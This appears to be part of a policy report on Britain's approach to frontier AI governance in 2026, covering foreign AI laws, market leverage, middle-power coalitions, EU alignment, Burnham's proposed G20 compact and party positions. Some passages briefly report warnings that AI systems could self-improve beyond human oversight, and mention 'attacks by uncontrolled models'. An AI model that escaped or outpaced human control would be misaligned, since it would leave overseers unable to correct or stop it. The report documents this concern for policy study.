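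Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) reports that the British and Canadian governments announced Britain's partnership with the Canadian institute in June 2025, around the G7 summit in Alberta. In November 2026 Narayan and his Norwegian counterpart said they would explore closer work between the AI Security Institute and AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* also mentions making the two countries' approaches to governing AI more "interoperable", which is easier to propose while neither has its own law on frontier AI.

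### The laws Britain might have influenced

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, and the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models as well as many uses of AI. The table compares the AI Act with the two better-known state laws.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 for general-purpose models; fines possible a year later | January 2026 | January 2027 |
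| Training computation that triggers the strictest duties | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations, by a developer with revenue above $500 million | The same as California |
| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect models from theft | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours |
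| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU $1.2 billion in fines, but California only $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model to check that its developer is obeying the act. California relies more on publicity, since a company can be embarrassed or fined if it breaks the safety rules it has published.

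The safety framework owes more to British diplomacy than any other provision does. At the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. California then made publication compulsory, and its legislators noted that leading developers were already doing so voluntarily. A framework is also part of the code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's act.

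Anthropic published a framework of this kind in September 2023, before Bletchley, so Britain did not invent the idea. But Britain and South Korea helped turn the practice of one or two companies into something that a large company would look odd refusing, which made it easier to legislate for. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the scientific report that Britain funds, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code, though neither this link nor Britain's promotion of frameworks amounts to a British rule in a foreign law.

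Britain has exported a rule of this kind before. Its data protection regulator wrote a code requiring online services to protect children's privacy by default, and in 2022 California passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code Act modelled on it. California's legislators could start from British definitions and duties that companies were already following. Industry lawyers soon persuaded an American court to block the act.

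Foreign legislators had nothing similar from Britain to use on frontier AI. They have to specify which models a law covers, what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report it and who can see the report. Speeches and declarations don't include these details, and the institute's testing agreements with companies are private. When New York's governor wanted changes to the RAISE Act, she brought much of it into line with California's law, which already covered most of these details.

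The delay to Kyle's draft bill was badly timed for Britain. The bill was due by the end of 2024. If he had published it then, officials abroad could have read it before the EU finished its code in July 2025, California passed its law that September and New York's governor signed hers in December. Some might have ignored it, but a bill that turned existing testing agreements into legal duties would have been the obvious model for a government that wanted something lighter than the EU's act.

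Ritchie and colleagues consider Britain's international leverage "limited", partly because it lacks China's economic weight, but think it could still lead by example, showing how a democracy can benefit from AI while managing the risks. They recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, working from broad principles. A law based on such principles would take longer to go out of date than one full of technical thresholds, but it would be harder for other countries to copy because most of the important details would be in the regulator's guidance.

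Australia may now provide the model. The compulsory standards it announced in November 2026 would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly. A parliamentary committee has since suggested giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a company's systems, Piper Alderman reports. The committee also suggested that companies training their models outside Australia could meet the requirements through the network of safety institutes.

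If Australia adopts that idea, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute could help a company comply with Australian law. This would give the institute some legal importance without a British Act. But these are only recommendations, and the company would still have to give the institute access to the model.

### How much a market can demand

The Brussels effect could give a British law influence even if no other government copied it, provided companies found the British market worth the trouble of complying. In 2024 the world economy produced about $110 trillion at market exchange rates. Liam Byrne has proposed a group of Britain, Europe, India, Canada and Japan. If "Europe" means the EU, the figures are roughly as follows.

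| Market | Output in 2024 | Share of the world | Revenue of a $40 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $3.6 trillion | 3.3% | $1.3 billion |
| EU | $19.4 trillion | 17.6% | $7.1 billion |
| Britain, EU, India, Canada and Japan | $33.1 trillion | 30.1% | $12 billion |

The last column assumes that a developer earns $40 billion a year and that its sales in each market are proportional to economic output there. If a safety law cost the developer $50 million a year, mostly for staff who write reports and help outside testers, it would probably obey the law in all three markets, including Britain. If the law instead cost $2 billion, perhaps by delaying a worldwide launch, that would be more than the developer earns in Britain but much less than it earns in the EU. Britain might then have to do without the model.

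This calculation is crude. Companies care about profit more than revenue, and Britain may buy more AI than its share of output suggests. But it shows that a small market has some leverage. Britain could probably insist on incident reports and access for testers, which cost companies little, but not on anything that would seriously delay a company's best model.

In the Brussels effect, companies that comply with an EU law also follow it elsewhere. Whether they do so depends partly on what the law requires. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in many countries, so safety work done for the EU should also benefit users elsewhere. Reporting is easier to confine to the EU, since a developer can tell the AI Office about an accident without telling the British government. A developer can also release the same model later in Europe than in America.

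The theory therefore predicts that if Britain acted alone, companies would obey rules that were cheap to follow but have little reason to apply them abroad. The EU should have more effect on how companies train and test models, and Britain will get some of the benefit whether or not it legislates. Byrne's group would have a larger share of world output than the United States, which has about 26%, so few companies could afford to leave the group's market.

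Size doesn't guarantee that companies will cooperate, though. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, although the AI Act still applies to it. The group's 30% matters only if its members adopt the same rule, because companies could seek an exception under each of five different laws.

### The case for middle powers

Some middle powers have already acted together without Britain. In September 2026 more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, were backing a Finnish declaration that called for human control of AI and compulsory testing of frontier models before release. Britain had not signed when Burnham went to the United Nations that month, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

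Darren Jones, a minister under Starmer, urged him to sign the declaration and try to broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply it. Jones thought the government wanted to stay aligned with the United States partly because of the AI Security Institute's special access to American models. If he is right, the access that gives Britain its technical authority also makes it reluctant to join its "natural allies" in asking for binding rules. Germany had less to lose by signing because it had no equivalent arrangement to protect.

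Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, said that middle powers and developing countries could pool their resources, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. They might share the cost of testers and computing, or agree on one incident form. A company is also more likely to answer one joint request from five governments than five separate ones. The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report* adds that no single country can deal with all the risks, because the technology and its suppliers cross borders.

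Distrust of the United States is another reason. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported that some of the experts who met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss Bengio's report feared Washington was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. Several thought Canada could lead a coalition. The Commons science committee said recent American restrictions showed that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, MLex reported. A coalition wouldn't restore access to an American model, but Washington might be slower to withhold one from a large group of allies than from Britain alone.

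The members would have to want similar things, however. Japan's main AI law, passed in 2025, has no penalties, and India has preferred guidelines to a new law. The G7 leaders' summit statement on AI that year focused on growth and adoption, as Shamir and Khullar complain, although five of the seven countries had their own safety institutes. Germany and Italy had only the EU's AI Office. Shamir and Khullar suggest that the G7 begin by sharing intelligence on AI-enabled attacks and doing joint research on testing, which would be useful even to governments that disagree about regulation.

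It is also unclear who would lead. One Singaporean entrepreneur told The Straits Times that his country could become a neutral place to test AI because both the United States and China trust it. Burnham makes a similar claim for Britain, and others support Canada. More fundamentally, a coalition of middle powers leaves out the two countries where companies build most frontier models. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both to secure global guardrails.

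A worldwide limit on training would need Chinese and American consent, but the coalition's members could enforce rules for selling AI in their own markets without it. They would still have to put up with any retaliation, and a country that depends on American protection might give way first.

### Moving closer to the EU

Britain could join a large market more quickly by aligning with the EU, which already has an AI law. At a summit in Brussels in November 2026, Britain and the EU agreed to launch a Digital Partnership in early 2027. The joint statement says the partnership "could cover" AI, "including AI security and safety", and subjects such as quantum technology and digital wallets, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*.

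ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reported that the UK and EU had yet to decide how the partnership would work. In their statement, they also referred to "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", so neither side was promising to adopt the other's AI rules.

Britain was willing to go further on supply chains. Where it agrees with the EU to cooperate on a particular supply chain, Britain will ensure results consistent with the EU's measures. The list of supply chains includes emerging technologies. techUK says the two sides will review progress every four months. So Burnham does not object in principle to following European rules, but he had not accepted the same arrangement for frontier models.

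There is a good case for limited cooperation with the EU, which has legal powers over developers, while Britain has some of the world's most experienced government testers. Companies selling in the EU already have to assess their models under the AI Act, so giving Britain the documents from those assessments would take little extra work. Britain could accept them as meeting a British requirement and offer the AI Office help with testing in return. It would not have to copy the rest of the act, most of which concerns uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring.

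Full alignment with the EU's AI Act would be harder to defend. Britain no longer votes on EU laws, so it would have to follow changes it could not block. The US government has been threatening countries over rules it considers unfair to American companies, and might treat a British copy of the AI Act as another such rule. Ministers have not yet written simpler rules of their own, but full alignment would remove the chance to do so, which has been the main argument for a separate British approach since Brexit.

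British technology companies worry instead that the EU will shut them out. techUK supports the partnership but says the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would favour European suppliers, could wipe out nearly half of Britain's projected economic growth over five years. Its earlier analysis, reported by ITPro, estimated that around £20 billion of public contracts were at risk. Both estimates come from a lobby group whose members could lose business under the act.

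The dispute does not directly concern dangerous models, and agreeing on safety tests would not settle it. But the two may end up in the same negotiations, as happened with the United States, when an argument about food held up cooperation on AI. Britain would do better to keep any exchange of test results in a separate agreement, so that a quarrel over cloud contracts could not suspend it.

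## Burnham's proposal for a G20 agreement on AI safety

Burnham wants G20 leaders to adopt an agreement on AI safety, the Manchester Compact, when Britain hosts them on 27 and 28 November 2027. The EU is one of the group's 21 members, and Burnham also hopes to reach the United States and China through it. The Associated Press reported that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year-long G20 presidency. Burnham had shown little interest in the subject when he became prime minister.

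### How Burnham changed his mind

Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team were not ignoring AI but did not consider it a priority in itself. In early July, UnHerd (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that they planned to move Britain's AI strategy away from a "US-centric model" promoted by Peter Mandelson. The dispute was about whose technology Britain should rely on and had little to do with safety.

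A week after becoming prime minister, Burnham posted a video asking whether AI could build a train, and people in the technology industry mocked it, according to a Politico analysis that the Greek news site enikos.gr retold in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One official had the impression that Burnham did not care about AI at all when he arrived. Burnham later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

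Liz Kendall, Starmer's last technology secretary, told Politico that ministers had discussed putting AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency before Burnham took over. Burnham's allies say the Canadian and French leaders, British intelligence officials and King Charles were among those who then pressed the subject on him.

Burnham also faced questions about AI in Parliament, where Ed Davey asked him on 9 September about the model that Anthropic had withheld. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had just put the chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The following week the King hosted technology executives at Dumfries House in Scotland.

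Burnham referred to the King's meeting at the United Nations on 22 September, when he promised to make AI central to the G20 presidency. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he wanted global principles and standards that each country would implement itself. At the Labour Party conference soon afterwards, Kanishka Narayan played down the need for a British AI bill, so an international agreement was becoming the government's main promise on AI safety.

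*The Economist* asked Burnham in the autumn whether Britain could bring the United States and China together on supervising AI. He replied that it "feels challenging" but that governments had to aim for it, according to Hornung's *Burnham*.

### The attack on the benefits department

In the last week of November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, and the government took some of the department's services offline. One of Politico's sources said the attack convinced Burnham that the matter had become serious. He asked the AI Security Institute for a letter setting out its gravest concerns, in time for his appearance before the Commons Liaison Committee.

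On Saturday 28 November, Burnham telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The institute's letter is dated the next day, and he appeared before the committee on the Monday. He and his team were still working on his four principles for a G20 agreement that weekend. Some officials suspected that he simply needed a news story for the 90-minute hearing. His allies deny this, and the UN speech two months earlier supports them, though the haste may explain why the principles are so short.

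Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that AI tools had enabled it. Investigators had not established who was responsible. There was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data, and benefit payments continued. Burnham also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK noted that he gave no breakdown. Some of the increase may have come from victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

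The attack was better evidence for improving the government's computer security than for a treaty on AI development. Nothing Burnham disclosed suggests that an AI system had escaped human control. An attacker could have used an open model, which no developer can withdraw once it is released. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. He also promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but 10 Downing Street said the amendment would only commit ministers to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The rules might therefore still not apply to the department that was attacked.

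### What the institute told him

The letter, from de Zoete and Burnikell, is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. The table lists the letter's main claims, as reported by LBC, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* and HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*.

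| Claim | How certain the directors were |
|---|---|
| AI companies are using AI to build their next models | Stated as fact, with evidence that the trend is accelerating |
| AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement | "Highly uncertain", though the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" |
| Signs of this might appear only once it had begun | Stated as a possibility |
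| Current safety techniques have "significant limitations" | Stated as fact |
| These techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | "No reliable evidence" that they will |
| No known method fully ensures that models act as their developers intend | Stated as fact |
| AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it | "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" |

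The directors were confident about the present but much less confident about the future. Burnham read their caveats to MPs but left them out of his written statement that day, in which he said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". An uncertain warning can still justify acting early, particularly if the signs of danger may come late. But a government more worried about falling behind in AI can cite the same caveats as a reason to wait.

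The institute had measured the length of the cyber-security tasks that AI could complete on its own, and found that it was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still, ITPro reported. These figures show how quickly models are getting better at hacking, but they are weaker evidence of whether a model can do the work of an AI researcher, which self-improvement would require.

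Burnham also told the committee that he would chair a new AI Cabinet Committee, a group of ministers who take decisions for the whole cabinet. It could settle disputes between the three departments that have shared AI policy since July, which Narayan cannot do. It will matter less if Burnham loses interest, and his successor could abolish it without asking Parliament.

### The four guardrails

Burnham calls his principles "guardrails". Downing Street published them in one sentence, without definitions, deadlines or penalties, so readers have to use the wording and existing laws to infer what the principles would require.

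Under the guardrail on human control, AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Companies would have to monitor their models as they worked and be able to stop them. Governments would have to agree on how much human involvement was enough. One company might have a researcher approve every experiment a model proposed, while another had a manager read a monthly summary, and both could say that humans were in control. Burnham wants human control "at every level" of development but has not said whether that would forbid recursive self-improvement or only require someone to supervise it. Amodei's proposal for a fixed pause before a new model helps build the next one is much more specific.

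No company could meet a strict reading of this guardrail today, because the institute knows of no method that fully ensures a model does what its developer intends. The word "we" is also ambiguous, since a user in London, a company in California and the Chinese government may each want something different from the same model.

The guardrail on transparency would require developers to tell governments and the public about risks and to report incidents quickly. Each government would need an office to receive the reports. The G20 would have to agree on what counted as an incident, including whether near misses did, and on whether the duty covered models that a company used only internally. Its members would also need a common deadline, because New York and California already have different ones. Britain's cyber-security bill would give essential services 24 hours to report a serious attack.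 Some reports would have to stay private at first, because publishing a software flaw before it is fixed helps attackers.

Requiring AI developers to report incidents is probably the easiest guardrail to agree on, since the EU and some American states already have such rules. Britain is asking other countries to require this but has no such law itself, and its position would be stronger if it did.

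The guardrail on independent checks would require developers to give outside experts access to their models, records and probably their staff. The main gap is that Burnham has not said who these experts would be. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies commission their own assessments. A government institute would be more independent, but China is unlikely to let British officials examine its best models, and Washington had kept British testers away from new American ones only two months earlier. Each government could instead check its own companies and share the results, which would require a good deal of trust. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which would help a government that has a model to test but lacks the experts to test it. He also has not said what would happen to a developer that failed.

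Under the guardrail on public benefit, AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". It is hard to see how a company could break the part about science and medicine. Politico reported that Burnham included the benefits of AI to avoid dwelling only on disaster scenarios. Including them may also attract poorer countries, which have wanted more access to AI at every summit since Bletchley.

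Keeping AI from bad actors would require developers to check who their customers are and protect their models from theft. It might also rule out releasing the most capable models openly, which could put Burnham at odds with India. At the G20 summit of November 2025, Narendra Modi had already proposed a "global AI compact" to make AI human-centred, inclusive and open-source (Mehta, 2025, *Common AI framework key to future development*).

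### How the G20 decides

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Its members account for 85% of the world's output and two-thirds of the world's people, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*. For AI, the G20's great advantage over a coalition of middle powers is that it includes both the United States and China.

The G20 has no founding treaty and no means of enforcing its agreements. Leaders settle on a declaration by consensus, so any member can block wording it dislikes, and each government then decides whether to change its own laws. The presidency moves to another country every year. Like other summit hosts, that country controls the agenda, the first draft and the list of outside guests. Officials called sherpas, each representing a leader, do most of the negotiating before the summit.

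The host cannot choose the G20's members. Burnham has said that British sanctions will prevent Vladimir Putin from coming to Manchester. But Russia is still a member, and its officials could object to the compact.

The G20's consensus rule is somewhat flexible. The United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and declined to join its declaration, but the other members adopted it anyway. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes the declaration as calling for "human-centered" AI and help for countries with little AI of their own. Burnham could try the same approach in Manchester. However, the absence of the United States would weaken an agreement on frontier AI developers more than it would weaken a declaration on digital development, because most of those developers are American.

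The US has also used its own G20 presidency to push in the opposite direction. On 1 September 2026, a White House official said the US would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). The next day, every G20 member endorsed an American text, the Carolina Principles, at a ministerial meeting in North Carolina. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that under the principles governments should make rules sector by sector, avoid setting up AI regulators and consider the cost of delaying new products. The principles are not binding, and leaders are due to adopt them formally at Trump's golf resort near Miami in December.

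Britain is a G20 member, so Burnham's government supported this text less than three weeks before he promised the United Nations global standards. The two positions are compatible if the compact relies on technical standards that companies follow without a new regulator. The ministers' declaration has a section on standards, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). But if Britain later proposes an international inspectorate, opponents can cite the text it endorsed in North Carolina.

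### The precedents of 2009 and 2019

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the financial crisis. He told the United Nations that the G20 had formed small working groups in 2008 and that the method had worked. G20 leaders first met in Washington that November. In April 2009 Gordon Brown hosted their London summit, where they pledged an extra $1.1 trillion for the world economy. Burnham has a year to prepare, whereas Brown had less than five months after the Washington meeting.

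Brown also had advantages that Burnham lacks. Banks had already failed, and every leader could see the damage. Most of the money could go through the International Monetary Fund, which had existed since the 1940s, and committees of bank regulators already wrote common standards that national authorities could enforce. Many of the world's largest banks did business in London under British supervision. On AI, G20 leaders would be acting before the worst harm occurs, and few of their governments have a regulator for frontier models.

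The G20's AI principles of 2019 are closer to what Burnham could expect if the negotiations go badly. Japan, the host that year, took them from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Under them, AI should be transparent, safe and accountable, but they are not binding, and the United States and China went on competing after signing up to them. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. He sees this as the quiet growth of cooperation, but diplomats may equally write this way when a text commits their governments to nothing.

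Three of Burnham's guardrails overlap with the 2019 text. The compact would add to that text only if it included details it still lacks, such as a deadline for reporting incidents.

### The responses so far

Neither the United States nor China had publicly taken up the four guardrails by early December. Trump had already publicly dismissed any guardrail other than a strong president. China backed the Carolina Principles, so it does not oppose every joint text on AI. But in the same week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its best models from China. Chinese officials may therefore see a promise to keep AI from bad actors as a way for the United States to control the technology and withhold it from China.

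At the North Carolina meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, described a wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. But in October she said the EU's own AI Act could handle the risks, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). She was not replying to Burnham. If she is right about the act, the EU needs the compact less than Britain does and will have little reason to accept anything weaker.

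Around the time Virkkunen spoke, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a call for much stronger measures. They wanted an oversight body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and make serious incidents public, and they wanted frontier models cut off from outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thought the recent incidents came mostly from engineering mistakes.

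Companies have been somewhat friendlier. Hassabis and Sam Altman both called for international standards in North Carolina, where Altman also supported the American case for light regulation. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch of the King's Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. Under these, AI developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". But The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that the principles were not meant to shape future regulation, so attending committed the companies to very little.

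British critics mostly complain that the plan is vague. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed a lot of work. A Labour MP told Politico that Britain's approach was a mess and that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what it wanted from the G20. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) had been more hopeful in August, describing Britain as well placed to rally middle powers because of its safety research, its contacts with Washington and Beijing, and the Commonwealth. Those contacts will help only once British diplomats have a text to discuss.

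The institute was supposed to supply part of an agreement. Downing Street said it would publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, but on 4 December Politico still described them as future work. Andrew Strait, who led the institute's work on societal resilience until August, did not expect fully formed standards, which he said would take years to develop.

### Whether the timetable works

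Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to respond. If the length of cyber task that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will increase more than fivefold between his hearing and the Manchester summit. At the older rate of doubling every eight months, it would nearly triple. If negotiators agreed in the spring on which abilities made a model dangerous, most new models might have those abilities by the autumn.

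The G20 moves more slowly. Politico's sources expected no separate AI session in Miami, where they thought the war in Ukraine would dominate after Trump invited Russia. British officials planned to raise the guardrails in private, and Burnham might give a speech. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, said the first sherpa meetings, in December or January, and another in March usually settle what leaders will try to agree at the summit. Burnham therefore has about four months to turn his guardrails into a proposal that the United States and China would be willing to negotiate.

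Some people in government plan for Britain to begin with technical standards, many already under discussion, that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would follow, which they expect the United States, China or both to resist. The standards could be ready well before November 2027 and would fit the Carolina Principles. They would also resemble the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, which left each company to judge its own models.

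A senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as something like a "coalition of the willing", the name for the group of countries planning Ukraine's security after the war. That coalition has spent nearly two years on arrangements that are not yet in place. Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU could still agree in early 2027, before the summit, on one form for reporting AI incidents, and invite the rest of the G20 to adopt it in Manchester. If the four made the form a condition of selling in their markets, American companies would have to use it, whatever Trump thought of the compact. Britain would need to pass a law before it could impose that condition.

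## What the other parties would do after the next election

Burnham has until August 2029, the latest date for the next general election, to pass such a law. He says he will not call the election before 2029. The pollster Peter Kellner thinks voters can disregard that, because prime ministers deny planning an early election until they call one. Whoever wins will inherit the AI Security Institute, the companies' voluntary agreements and perhaps a Manchester Compact.

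### Who could govern

In July 2026 the research group More in Common projected that Reform UK would win 293 of the 650 seats in the Commons and Labour 110. By late September, two months after Burnham took over, it projected that Labour would be the largest party (More in Common, 2026). YouGov published a similar projection. But Electoral Calculus' *MRP Poll October 2026* (2026) gave Labour a comfortable majority, as did the firm's forecast from November's polls, which Mahmood (2026) reported in *Labour set for a comfortable majority if general election were held today*.

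| Projection | Published in 2026 | Labour | Conservatives | Reform UK | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More in Common | 26 September | 250 | 125 | 147 | Labour 76 seats short of a majority |
| YouGov | By early October | 241 | 130 | 123 | Labour 85 seats short |
| Electoral Calculus | 16 October | 353 | 90 | 81 | Labour majority of 56 |
| Electoral Calculus, reported by Mahmood | 1 December | 346 | 141 | 61 | Labour majority of 42 |

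The first three used MRP, which combines a large survey with data on each constituency's population to estimate the result there. Their estimates of Labour's seats differ by about 100, mostly because of small differences in vote share. More in Common had Labour two points ahead of Reform, and Electoral Calculus had it seven points ahead. That gap is equivalent to a swing of two and a half points, and More in Common calculated that a three-point swing would give Labour a majority. A two-point swing the other way would make Reform the largest party, and polls are often wrong by that much.

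Later polls differed just as widely. YouGov's poll of 22 and 23 November put Labour on 25% and the Conservatives and Reform on 22% each (UKNIP, *Labour Approval at 28% Under Burnham, YouGov Says*). Deltapoll also put both rivals on 22%, but had Labour on 33% (LondonLovesBusiness, *The Tories’ nightmare as one in three supporters would rather vote Farage*). Kellner (2026), in *Would Andy Burnham win an early election?*, averaged the findings of YouGov and four other pollsters at the start of November and got 29% for Labour.

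Labour also benefits from divisions on the right. Restore Britain, a party to the right of Reform, has taken some of Reform's voters. More in Common projected that Reform would finish second in 76 seats by a margin smaller than Restore's share of the vote, so Reform could gain dozens of seats if Restore collapsed.

On More in Common's September figures, Labour and the Liberal Democrats together would be 13 seats short of a majority, and adding the Scottish National Party would give them one. Reform and the Conservatives would be 54 short, though in July's figures they had 389 seats between them, easily enough to govern. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, has ruled out a pact with Reform, but the political scientist Tim Bale told AFP that the parties could still make a deal after the election, according to Eastern Eye's *Badenoch's Tories eye revival as Farage's Reform stumbles over donations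 row*. The election could be up to 32 months away, so a foreign government would be unwise to plan for only one of these outcomes.

### The Conservatives

Badenoch's main concern about AI in July 2026 was that Britain might "overregulate to the point where the companies don't even come here". She said of AI, "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it." She also compared it with the internet in the 1990s and wanted cheaper electricity for data centres (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*).

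After the attack on the benefits department, Badenoch accused Burnham of being "sleepy" about the dangers of AI. She wanted more spending on defence and on "sovereign capability", meaning technology that Britain controls itself, and said she could not "fathom" why he had abolished DSIT, according to Head Topics' *Badenoch Accuses Burnham of Ignoring AI Threats Before DWP Hack*.

These positions are compatible if Badenoch wants Britain to build AI and defend itself against it without regulating the companies that develop it. The AI Security Institute would fit that policy well, since it warns the government about attacks and cannot force companies to do anything. The Conservatives also founded it. But in these remarks Badenoch did not promise to keep the institute or recreate DSIT. If she did recreate the department, the institute could move for the second time in about three years.

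Some Conservatives may want more regulation than their leader does. Two Conservatives, John Cooper and Alison Griffiths, sit on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which in November called for a frontier AI law and a regulator. Committees usually try to agree their reports across party lines, but their recommendations do not bind any party.

Badenoch said Burnham's November agreement with the EU would cost too much and distract from bigger problems. She would therefore be unlikely to adopt the EU's AI Act if she became prime minister.

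### Reform UK

Nigel Farage's clearest positions are on subjects close to frontier AI. In July 2025 Reform promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, one of the British laws that Washington dislikes most. Farage also said Burnham's agreement with the EU would turn Britain into a "vassal state" that had to obey European rules, according to Head Topics' *Burnham's EU reset deal triggers backlash as critics warn of vassal state*. That objection would rule out copying the EU's AI law, and probably most other forms of alignment with it.

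Farage has been an ally of Donald Trump for years, which might help a Reform government if Washington withheld a model again. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, so if the election takes place that summer, Farage would be dealing with a different president.

None of this shows what Reform would do with the institute. A party that dislikes regulation could see it as an unnecessary cost or, as Sunak did, as a useful alternative to a law. Reform's objections to the Online Safety Act are mainly about free speech, which has not been part of the institute's remit since February 2025.

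### The Liberal Democrats and the Greens

Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, has gone much further than Burnham. In September 2026 he called for a treaty to "press pause on super-intelligent AI" and for an International AI Safety Agency, which Britain could host. *Ed Davey calls for AI 'pause' as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal* (Alencar, 2026) described this as the strongest criticism of AI by any leading British politician. Davey also attacked the defence partnership that Burnham had just agreed with Trump, saying it made Britain more dependent on an administration "in the pocket of the tech bros".

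Davey's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. They can weigh uranium and put seals on equipment. Inspectors enforcing a pause on AI would have to work out what a data centre was computing, which is harder. The United States and China would also have to let them in. Trump's opposition to worldwide AI rules makes that unlikely while he is in office.

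The Liberal Democrats' 2024 manifesto proposed a regulatory framework for AI across the economy, common international standards for testing and audit, and British membership of a technology council run by the United States and the EU. In coalition talks, a Labour prime minister would find these demands easier to accept than a global pause. Burnham already wants international standards, and Labour could need the Liberal Democrats' projected 63 seats to govern.

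The Greens' 2024 manifesto supported a precautionary approach to AI regulation, aligned with Europe's. It also gave more attention to bias, privacy and workers' rights than Labour's did, so a government that depended on the Greens might face pressure to study these harms again, at the institute or elsewhere.

The Greens' chance of influencing a government has shrunk. Their poll support fell from a record 21% in March 2026 to about 11% in October, and their leader, Zack Polanski, lost a London by-election that month, according to Mora, in *El ‘efecto Burnham’ frena el auge de los partidos de protesta*. More in Common projected that they would win three seats. Even three votes could matter in a hung parliament, but a party that small would probably use its bargaining power on something other than frontier AI.

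### Campaigns across the parties

Support for regulation extends beyond the smaller parties. In December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers backed a call organised by ControlAI, a group campaigning to prohibit superintelligence, for AI rules. They included Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

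The statement they supported was milder than ControlAI's own aim. They asked the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A politician who wanted only compulsory testing could sign that. But one Labour supporter, writing for LabourList, wanted the AI Security Institute to enforce a ban on superintelligence. The wording was also tied to Labour's manifesto, so it would put less pressure on a government that had made no such promise.

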